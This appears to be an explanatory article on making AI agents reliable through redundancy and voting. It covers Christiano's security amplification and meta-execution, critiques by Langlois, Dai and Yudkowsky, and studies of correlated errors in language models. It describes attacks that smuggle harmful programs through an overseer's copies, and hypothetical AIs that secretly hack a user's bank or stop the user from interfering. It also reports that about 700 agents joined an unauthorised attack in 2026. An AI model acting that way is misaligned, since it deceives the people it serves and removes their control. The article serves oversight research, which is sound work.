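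An attacker might get round this with an argument that convinces the first copy and also makes the record of that copy's reasoning look convincing. A record of how somebody judged that record would look convincing too, and so on at every level. Christiano called this a kind of fixed point, because further rounds of meta-execution would not change its effect. More rounds could then never make attacks harder to find than this argument. For example, attacks might take 10⁸ tries to find at first and become 1,000 times harder to find with each round. If such an argument could be found in 10¹⁵ tries, the third round would reach that limit and later rounds would add nothing.

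Christiano found it very hard to think of a plausible example. He also wondered whether an argument that survived every level of checking would be unreasonable. That reply is weaker if all the copies share a mistaken belief about what counts as good reasoning, because each check would repeat the mistake.

His third example was an intuition that a person can't break down any further. A thought experiment about simulations and torture, for instance, might make someone panic and answer irrationally, and an attacker could build an argument that depends on that answer. The copies can change the argument around the question to see whether the answer holds up, but eventually they have to rely on an intuitive judgment.

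### Measuring how unusual a query is

In a later essay Christiano tried to make the argument more precise. He imagined generating queries at random by choosing among many well-meaning strategies, such as asking about events in his own life. Half the time, the process instead generates a larger query and picks one of the smaller queries that arise in answering it. If µ(Q) is the probability that the process produces query Q, its complexity is

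k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

With logarithms to base 2, a query that appears once in a billion draws has a complexity of about 30 bits.

Attackers usually have many possible attacks to choose from. Christiano defined the complexity of an attacker's probability distribution over queries, η, as the largest value of log(η(Q)/µ(Q)) for any query Q. Suppose there are 10¹² attacks, and µ gives each one a probability of 10⁻²⁰. Each attack has a complexity of 66 bits, but the distribution of an attacker who picks one uniformly at random has a complexity of only log₂ 10⁸, or 27 bits. This matches the difficulty of finding an attack, since about one in 10⁸ queries drawn from µ is an attack.

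The argument for security then has four steps:

1. Let k_A be the complexity of the simplest attack on one agent. Every query below k_A is safe.
2. Suppose every query above some basic level k₀ splits into strictly simpler queries, and k₀ is below k_A.
3. A query of complexity k_A then splits into queries below k_A, which are all safe.
4. If a group behaves well whenever its members do, the simplest attack on the group must therefore be more complex than k_A.

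Each round repeats the argument with groups in place of agents, so the simplest attack keeps getting more complex.

### Why a shared subquery is simpler

The second step depends on an explanation of why splitting a query makes it simpler. Christiano gives the example of the subquery "when did [a] happen?", which can arise from asking whether [a] caused the Great Depression or whether [a] was a consequence of the Spanish flu. The random process produces this subquery more often because many larger queries lead to it.

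If each larger query Qᵢ has N subqueries, and the process picks a random subquery half the time, then a subquery Q′ satisfies

µ(Q′) ≥ Σ µ(Qᵢ) / 2N.

Q′ is therefore no more complex than the original query if that query makes up at most 1/(2N) of the total probability of all the larger queries that lead to Q′. With 16 subqueries (N = 16), that limit is 1/32, so each subquery has to leave out about 5 bits of information about the original query. If a copy passes on the full text of its question, it leaves out nothing, so the next copy is just as exposed.

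For example, suppose 100 equally likely queries, each with 16 subqueries, all lead to Q′. Then Q′ is at least 100/32 (about three) times as likely as each of them, so its complexity is at least 1.6 bits lower. If only ten queries lead to Q′, the bound does not guarantee any reduction.

Christiano was sure this definition of complexity was not the right one. He thought an important ingredient would be a way of splitting queries in which the graph joining subqueries to larger queries is a small-set expander. In such a graph, any small set of subqueries connects to a much larger set of queries. An attacker then could not confine the computation to a few strange subqueries that rarely arise elsewhere.

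The expander wiring in reliable circuits has a similar property, but there the spread lets correct lines outvote wrong ones at each gate. Christiano's scheme has no vote at this stage, and the spread would show only that the subqueries are common. A circuit designer can also choose the wiring and prove that it expands, whereas the graph in Christiano's scheme depends on how agents split questions. Christiano suggested the property without proving that it would be enough, and the circuit theorems are only analogous, so they don't guarantee that his scheme works.

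### Testing the simplest queries

The argument also requires the most basic queries to be safe. Christiano thought people could test this directly. Someone who writes a query every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week produces about 200,000 a year, and ten people produce two million. He expected them to find attacks 10 to 1,000 times more often by looking for likely ones than by sampling at random, so their year of work would match testing between 20 million and two billion random queries.

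He felt "pretty safe" assuming that 10⁸ random queries contain no attack on a careful overseer aware of the known risks. He felt "pretty unsafe" assuming the same of 10³⁰, and did not know where attacks would start to appear between those numbers. The table shows how many rounds it would take to raise the difficulty of finding an attack from 10⁸ to 10³⁰ tries, assuming 16 subqueries per query and the gain per round given by the bound.

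| Equally likely queries that share each subquery | Gain in difficulty per round | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | none | never |
| 100 | 3 times | 45 |
| 1,000 | 31 times | 15 |
| 10,000 | 313 times | 9 |

The method therefore depends heavily on how much the subqueries have in common. Even 15 rounds would need 16¹⁵ basic queries, or about 10¹⁸, without distillation between rounds.

### Safe parts, unsafe program

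Christiano later added a note to his 2016 proposal saying meta-execution can't work on its own, though he still considered the basic approach plausible. In 2018 his contest, *Prize for probable problems*, offered at least $10,000 for the best arguments that his whole approach would fail. In the discussion of the contest, he said one reader's comment had already forced him to lower his goals for security amplification.

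Eric Langlois won $3,000 for pointing out that meta-execution is Turing complete, so with enough resources it can carry out any computation a computer can. One pointer can hold the contents of a computer's memory and another can mark the current position in it. An attacker might therefore send an input that makes the copies run a harmful program, even though each copy sees only a harmless step.

Langlois compared this with return-oriented programming, an attack in which a hacker strings together fragments of a program's existing code to make it do something new. He expected any version of meta-execution that could answer general questions to have the same weakness. William Saunders added that showing each copy less of the input may also make it harder for the system to detect problems.

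In meta-execution, the input influences which questions the copies ask next, and making each copy safer doesn't protect that choice of questions. Von Neumann's networks avoid this problem because their wiring is fixed, so an input can change only the signals.

### What an overseer loses by seeing only fragments

Wei Dai, a regular critic of Christiano's approach, gave translation as an example of a skill that people can't divide into small steps. A translator learns from many examples and may be able to use that knowledge only by reading whole sentences. The only way Dai knew for a group of copies to match the best translation software under these restrictions was to imitate the software's artificial neurons one by one, ignoring everything they knew about the languages.

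Christiano accepted the loss and proposed to keep splitting tasks, even if the system eventually knew no French and could only recommend consulting a dictionary. He called the result an impoverished overseer, able to answer perhaps only the billion most common queries. The system could still learn French from books or people, but it would have to weigh the benefit of each outside source against the risk of an attack.

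This reply works only if enough impoverished overseers can together reason about anything important. Christiano called this property universality. In *Towards formalizing universality* he tried to define it by asking whether a question-answering system is better informed than any particular simpler computation. He hoped that a small set of simple questions could serve as a core for all other reasoning. He gave about a 50 per cent chance that amplification, if it worked well, would use a core that people understood explicitly.

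Dai's larger worry, which won $5,000 in the same contest, was that corrigibility might be like translation. Helping someone requires a good sense of what they mean, what they value and how to keep them in control, and people can't fully explain how they judge these things. An overseer that learned only fragments of this would take requests too literally. Learning the rest from other people doesn't remove the dilemma, because large pieces of information might contain attacks on those people and small pieces might leave out what the system needs.

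Dai gave the example of an AI that he asks to make money and that secretly hacks into his bank because it doesn't know he would object. Christiano called this a failure of competence and not of corrigibility. In his view, the AI would be incorrigible if it hid the hack to avoid being corrected. This distinction lowers the standard the fragments have to meet, but the system must still be competent enough to avoid irreversible mistakes.

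### Does a group inherit good behaviour?

Even if no copy ever falls for an attack, the group might still behave badly. In an example from Christiano, one copy asks what the user wants and gets a description of the user's values, and another asks which behaviour is best according to those values. Both questions look innocent, but the best plan might include stopping the user from interfering, even though no copy aimed for that. Christiano thought the second copy should instead ask what to do given its best guess about the user's values, which allows for the guess being wrong. He also worried that ideas that spread well through the group might come to pursue goals of their own.

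Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI made this the centre of his 2018 critique. He compared the group to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following rules. The room as a whole might understand Chinese, but the person inside couldn't order the food they like in Chinese. Similarly, good people who each carry out one step of a program have no control over what the program does if they don't understand it.

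Yudkowsky then asked Christiano how copies of an agent could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks that uses advanced calculus. Each copy would work for one day, know arithmetic and be able to learn algebra by evening. Yudkowsky could not see how they would do it except by running a powerful AI program that none of them understood. If the group instead searched for whatever its members approved of, he expected the result to manipulate them.

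Christiano agreed that well-meaning agents can carry out a harmful search together. He argued that bad behaviour comes from specific kinds of optimisation, and hoped to start with weak agents that avoid these kinds and combine the agents without introducing any of them. The two disagreed about how much of thinking can be divided into steps that people understand, and Christiano wanted to settle this with experiments on simple tasks.

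Yudkowsky also questioned distillation. It is easy to test whether a program solves a Rubik's cube, but much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as secretly sending phone signals. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would not add such hidden behaviour, but Yudkowsky thought producing one would take an extremely powerful AI. Christiano agreed that he could not rely on exact imitation, and hoped a smarter overseer could inspect how the trained agent reached its decisions. A later commenter argued that progress in language models had made good imitation look much less demanding than it did in 2018.

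Von Neumann's redundancy protects a design that is already correct, so Yudkowsky's objection does not apply to it. Christiano's agents have to create the design as they work, and neither voting nor meta-execution shows that the design is good.

Christiano thought experiments could help answer many of these questions, since people can play the part of the copies. He spent part of one summer trying meta-execution in a programming project, and became more optimistic about his claims but was unsure that it was a practical way to write programs. Interest has since faded. A reader who searched the forum LessWrong found only one passing reference to security amplification or meta-execution in three years, and asked whether people had judged the problem unimportant or run out of ideas. We found no revival of either proposal in 2025 or 2026.

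## Do language models' errors behave like gate failures?

When Christiano made his proposals in 2016, no AI system could do the work he intended for his agents. AI agents now usually run on a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly drawing the next word, or piece of a word, at random from a weighted list of possibilities. A model can therefore answer a question correctly on one run and incorrectly on another, much like a gate that occasionally fails. Researchers have since measured how often these errors occur, whether they coincide, and how many of them voting removes. Almost all of this work counts mistakes on tasks with known answers, and very little concerns misbehaviour.

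### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system built to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The goal is to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed, without moving more than one disk at a time or placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER made all of them correctly.

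A language model that makes one mistake in 1,000 moves gets through 1,000 moves without an error only 37 per cent of the time, and has practically no chance of getting through a million. In earlier tests, models that wrote out the whole solution in one go usually failed once the puzzle had more than five or six disks. MAKER instead handles each move separately:

1. It gives the language model the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asks only for the next move and the position that results.
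2. It discards any answer that is very long or in the wrong format, because such answers often come from confused reasoning.
3. It keeps asking until one answer has k more votes than any other.
4. It uses the winning position as the starting point for the next move.

To see how large k has to be, suppose each answer is right with probability p, and take the worst case, in which all wrong answers are the same. If the right answer wins after j wrong votes, it has received j + k right ones, and that sequence has probability p^(j+k)(1 − p)^j. Swapping right and wrong votes gives an equally long sequence in which the wrong answer wins, and its probability is smaller by a factor of

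r^k, where r = (1 − p)/p.

This factor is the same for every sequence, so the vote is right with probability 1/(1 + r^k). All s moves are right with probability (1 + r^k)^(−s), and for small errors the chance of failure is about s · r^k. To keep that chance constant, k has to grow with the logarithm of s. Each vote increases the right answer's lead by 2p − 1 on average, so a move takes about k/(2p − 1) votes, and the total number of votes grows as s log s, as the number of components does with von Neumann's bundles.

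The table gives the lead needed to solve the 20-disk puzzle with a probability of at least 95 per cent.

| Error per answer | Lead needed (k) | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 | 3.0 |
| 1% | 4 | 4.1 |
| 10% | 8 | 10.0 |

With an error rate of 0.1 per cent, a task a thousand times longer would need a lead of only four votes. Von Neumann's method needs far more redundancy. With gates that err 0.5 per cent of the time, it would need bundles of more than 7,000 lines to make each step equally reliable. MAKER would need a lead of four votes at the same error rate, because an ordinary computer with negligible errors counts the votes and stores the position.

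The single-move steps are essential. If each answer covered 1,000 moves and the model erred on 1 per cent of moves, only about one answer in 23,000 would be entirely correct. Nearly all the others would contain several errors and match no other answer, so no answer would have a majority.

For the full run, Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, with k = 3. In their trials, more expensive models that reason at length before answering were not accurate enough on single moves to justify their price.

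### Why the puzzle suits voting

Each step in this solution has exactly one correct move, and a program can check whether two answers match. The position on the pegs contains everything the next call needs, so the agents never rely on a private plan of the kind that worried Christiano. The model also receives the strategy, which is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the last move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it in place.

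The model therefore had to carry out a correct plan, not find one. Meyerson and colleagues call these abilities execution and insight, and leave insight mostly to future work. In a preliminary experiment, agents also voted on how to split up a multiplication problem. With enough votes, they multiplied two five-digit numbers correctly every time and two six-digit numbers about 95 per cent of the time.

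*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) uses the theory of error-correcting codes to study when networks of agents become reliable, and finds the same general structure in MAKER. The paper excludes ordinary debate between language models from its mathematical model because their messages can be persuasive and confidently wrong.

MAKER also depends on errors falling on different moves in different runs. Meyerson and colleagues checked this by running gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 random moves, and found no move that it got wrong both times. But if the model makes about one error in 1,000 moves, each run has only about ten errors, so the test could miss even a fairly strong tendency to repeat some of them.

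The full run is a better test. If errors were independent, the first two answers would both be wrong on at most one or two of its million moves. Both were wrong much more often when Meyerson and colleagues accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding those answers removed some of these double errors. Answers longer than about 700 tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model writes) were right only about 90 per cent of the time.

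One move took 18 votes. The model received each peg as a list of disks from bottom to top, but the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print treated the first disk on one list as the top one, and so moved disk 13 instead of disk 2. They then wrote the 13 at different ends of the new list, which split the wrong votes between two answers. The right answer won, and votes taken afterwards increased its lead. If a wrong answer had been the most likely one on even one of the million moves, voting would probably have ruined the whole solution, and a larger k would have made that more likely.

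### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

A language model in a long conversation has the kind of feedback von Neumann warned about, because its earlier answers become part of the input for its next one.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a task that needs no planning. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. On each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Almost every model got the first turn right nearly every time. But even the best one in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 per cent chance of reaching turn 15 without an error. That implies an average error rate of at least 4.5 per cent per turn, far above its first-turn rate.

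The longer text might explain the decline by itself. To separate the effect of length from that of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, controlled how many were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the largest models they tried were still almost perfect, so length was not the main cause of their decline. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, and it fell in larger models too.

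An early error raises the error rate of everything after it. This breaks the independence assumption, and one vote at the end cannot repair it. Voting on every turn also helped only slightly in the experiments. Asking the models to recheck their earlier answers gave mixed results, because the checking used up space and introduced new mistakes.

Two other changes worked better. The first was to keep only the most recent turns in the history, which improved accuracy but is possible only when the task does not depend on older information. MAKER goes further and removes almost all of the history. The second change was to use models trained to write out their reasoning before they answer. In Qwen3 models of this type, accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer was wrong.

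More realistic tasks are harder to judge, because it is often unclear which step was the mistake. Sinha and colleagues read records of failed runs from three tests of AI agents and estimated that 20 to 48 per cent of the failures, depending on the test, resembled this pattern of errors leading to more errors.

Their results also show roughly how rare errors on a single step had become by 2025. GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, could add up 2,176 numbers in one turn and be right at least 80 per cent of the time. If its errors were independent and equally likely at each step, it made about one error in 10,000 steps, a fiftieth of the error rate of the gates in von Neumann's main example. For steps this simple, whether errors coincide matters more than how often they occur.

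### Different models, same wrong answers

Copies of one model may fail together, so an engineer might use models from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how much this helps. They counted how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong had chosen the same wrong option.

| Source of the answers | Models | Agreement if wrong choices were random | Actual agreement |
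|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's HELM leaderboard | 71 | 33% | 60% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12.7% | 42.3% |

When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to choose the same wrong option if they were more accurate. On HELM, two models of average accuracy from different companies did so about 60 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues estimate that this rises to 74 per cent if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company adds only about two percentage points on HELM, and about seven on the Hugging Face leaderboard. One model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

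Models can often give the same wrong answer without sharing a hidden flaw. If one of three wrong options attracts 70 per cent of wrong answers and the other two attract 15 per cent each, two models that choose independently will agree 53.5 per cent of the time when both are wrong. Mistakes in the answer key would also raise measured agreement, because accurate models that all gave the right answer would be counted as making the same error. A popular wrong option harms voting as much as a shared flaw does, but a faulty answer key would make the problem look worse than it is.

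This measure also leaves out how often two models fail on the same question in the first place. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed one that takes account of all the answers, right and wrong. Two accurate models agree most of the time simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that independent models of the same accuracy would have:

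κ = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the probability that the two models give the same answer, calculated from the probabilities they assign to each option. c_exp is the agreement expected by chance if each model spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options. Suppose two models each give the right answer 80 per cent of the time on questions with four options. They would agree by chance on 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or 65.3 per cent, of questions. If they actually agree on 80 per cent, κ is 0.42. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

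Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. On both sets of questions, κ was higher for more accurate models. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. They did not establish its cause, but they found that the trend was stronger in models further trained to follow instructions.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge whether the written answers of 39 others were correct. The judges gave higher marks to models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' true accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a larger Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Qwen model scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51. Voting schemes like Christiano's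 depend on agents recognising bad proposals, and these results suggest that agents are worse at this when a proposal contains an error they would have made themselves.

Models have improved greatly since those studies, but their errors still coincide. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested language models as judges of which of two answers was better. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Google's Gemini. If two judges are each wrong 10 per cent of the time, a correlation of 0.42 means both are wrong in 4.8 per cent of cases, compared with 1 per cent if their errors were independent. The correlation between a leading model and a weaker one with openly published weights was only 0.07. Adding weaker models therefore provided more independent evidence, but it did not always make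 the majority verdict more accurate.

### How much a committee gains

A standard formula converts correlation into a number of effective votes. If N votes have an average error correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces random variation as much as

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent votes would. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives the example of eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3, which count as 2.6. Even an unlimited number would count as only 1/0.3, or 3.3. For judges with a correlation of 0.42, the limit is 2.4. The formula describes variation, not the error rate of the majority, but it explains why large committees often gain so little.

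*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of its multiple-choice questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. The weaker models alone cannot explain this, because fifteen independent models that were each right only 70 per cent of the time would produce a correct majority on 95 per cent of questions. The real models tended to get the same questions wrong, and on average 87 per cent of those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option.

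In the Colombian test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 leading models, proves that no method of choosing among the models' answers can exceed this kind of ceiling on accuracy, because every available answer to the remaining questions is wrong. If 15 models were each wrong 30 per cent of the time independently, they would all be wrong on about one question in 70 million. In the test they were all wrong on 1.6 per cent, which sets a floor on the error rate like the one that common-cause failures create. The vote fell far short of the 98.4 per cent ceiling, because knowing that one of the answers is right does not tell us which.

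*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fits a mathematical model to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks. In the model, a hidden feature of each case makes all the language models more or less likely to err together, and some error remains however large the committee is. The fitted model predicted the losses from wrong decisions on new cases. When wrongly accepting something is worse than wrongly rejecting it, or the reverse, shared errors can change how large a majority the committee should require. Adjusting the required majority can reduce the losses from errors that adding members would not remove.

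### Asking one model many times

Running one model repeatedly and taking the most common answer is called self-consistency. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites an early gain of 17.9 percentage points from this method on a test of school mathematics, and argues that the errors were closer to independent than to fully shared. A gain of that size shows that the right answer was often the model's most likely one, even when a single run missed it, but not that this was true of every question.

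Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, found that the accuracy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, could first rise and then fall as they added votes. Their explanation was the mixture of easy and hard questions described earlier. Suppose a share α of two-option questions is easy and the model is right on them with probability p₁, above one half. On the hard questions it is right with probability p₂, below one half. When accuracy rises and then falls, the best number of votes is about

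K = 2 ln[α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] / ln[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))].

If 80 per cent of questions are easy, p₁ = 0.95 and p₂ = 0.45, this gives 4.3, which fits the best committee size of five in the earlier example. An engineer who can estimate these three numbers from a small sample can therefore stop adding votes before they reduce accuracy.

With more than two possible answers, the right one can win a vote without a majority, as long as it is the most common. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) shows that if a wrong answer is the most common, the vote becomes certain to choose it as the number of attempts grows. Suppose the model gives the right answer 30 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer 40 per cent of the time. Ten attempts include at least one right answer 97 per cent of the time, but more attempts help only if something other than the vote can recognise the right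 answer.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared a single answer with a vote among 64 answers on difficult science questions, using small language models. Voting reduced accuracy on most of the questions, and the rate was similar on 151 questions set aside in advance to check it. Neither the amount of agreement among the answers nor the model's uncertainty about each word reliably identified the questions on which voting would reduce accuracy.

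Models that reason before answering are more accurate, but their remaining errors may be harder to outvote. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in the same models and collected 74,944 answers. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers were more likely to match when reasoning was on. If reasoning had no effect, the chance of all ten coming out this way would be 1 in 1,024. The practical loss was smaller than this suggests, because reasoning also reduced by a factor of 2.7 the number of questions on which a vote could change the result. Weighting answers by confidence did not reliably beat a plain majority vote in any of 280 combinations of method, model and test.

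Another possible remedy is to vary the instructions. *Model Capability Dominates* reports that telling different voters to use different strategies, such as trying small cases first or working backwards, did not improve the results in a mathematics competition for AI systems. Using a better model mattered much more. This does not rule out Christiano's idea of varying the wording, because he was concerned with particular phrases that trigger a failure, whereas a mathematics problem stays equally hard however one approaches it.

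### Random and systematic error

The share of error that a vote could remove depends on how much of it changes from run to run. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by splitting a model's error on each question into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers vary around that average. A model that always chooses the same wrong option has only bias. Hägele and colleagues ran each question at least 30 times and calculated variance as a share of total error. Their tests included science questions, programming tasks and multiple-choice questions about safety. The models they tested included Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, all from 2025.

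Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Those questions also tend to be harder, so Hägele and colleagues compared runs on the same question. Variance again made up a larger share of the error in the longer half of the runs, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

As models in the Qwen3 family got larger, their errors became more consistent from run to run on easy questions but not on the hardest ones. Errors on the hardest questions may have become less consistent, though that trend was noisy. Accuracy improved in both cases.

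These findings seem to conflict with Althoubi's, but Althoubi compared the same models with reasoning on and off, while Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter reasoning within a model. When they instead let models reason for longer, the share of variance fell slightly in all but one. Unusually long reasoning on a particular run may be a sign of confusion, as it was in MAKER.

Hägele and colleagues also tested averaging directly. They collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each of a set of science questions and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and bias did not change. For instance, if variance makes up 60 per cent of the error and bias the other 40 per cent, averaging 32 answers reduces the total by 58 per cent, and averaging more answers cannot reduce it by more than 60 per cent.

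Averaging also requires the chance to try again. An agent that has already sent a message or deleted a file cannot go back and take a vote, so random errors in its actions can accumulate. MAKER avoided this by voting on each move before making it.

Hägele and colleagues expect that failures of very capable AI will often look like industrial accidents rather than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measurements support this for tasks with a clear target. They note that bias could still become the main source of error if developers train a model towards the wrong target, because the model would then err consistently by achieving it.

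Their safety questions came closest to testing misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, gave a different response almost every time when asked about being disconnected. This is compatible with Christiano's assumption that bad agents are rare and separate, but answers to a questionnaire are weak evidence about what agents do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents had joined one unauthorised attack. These agents had been in contact with each other, so they were not independent samples.
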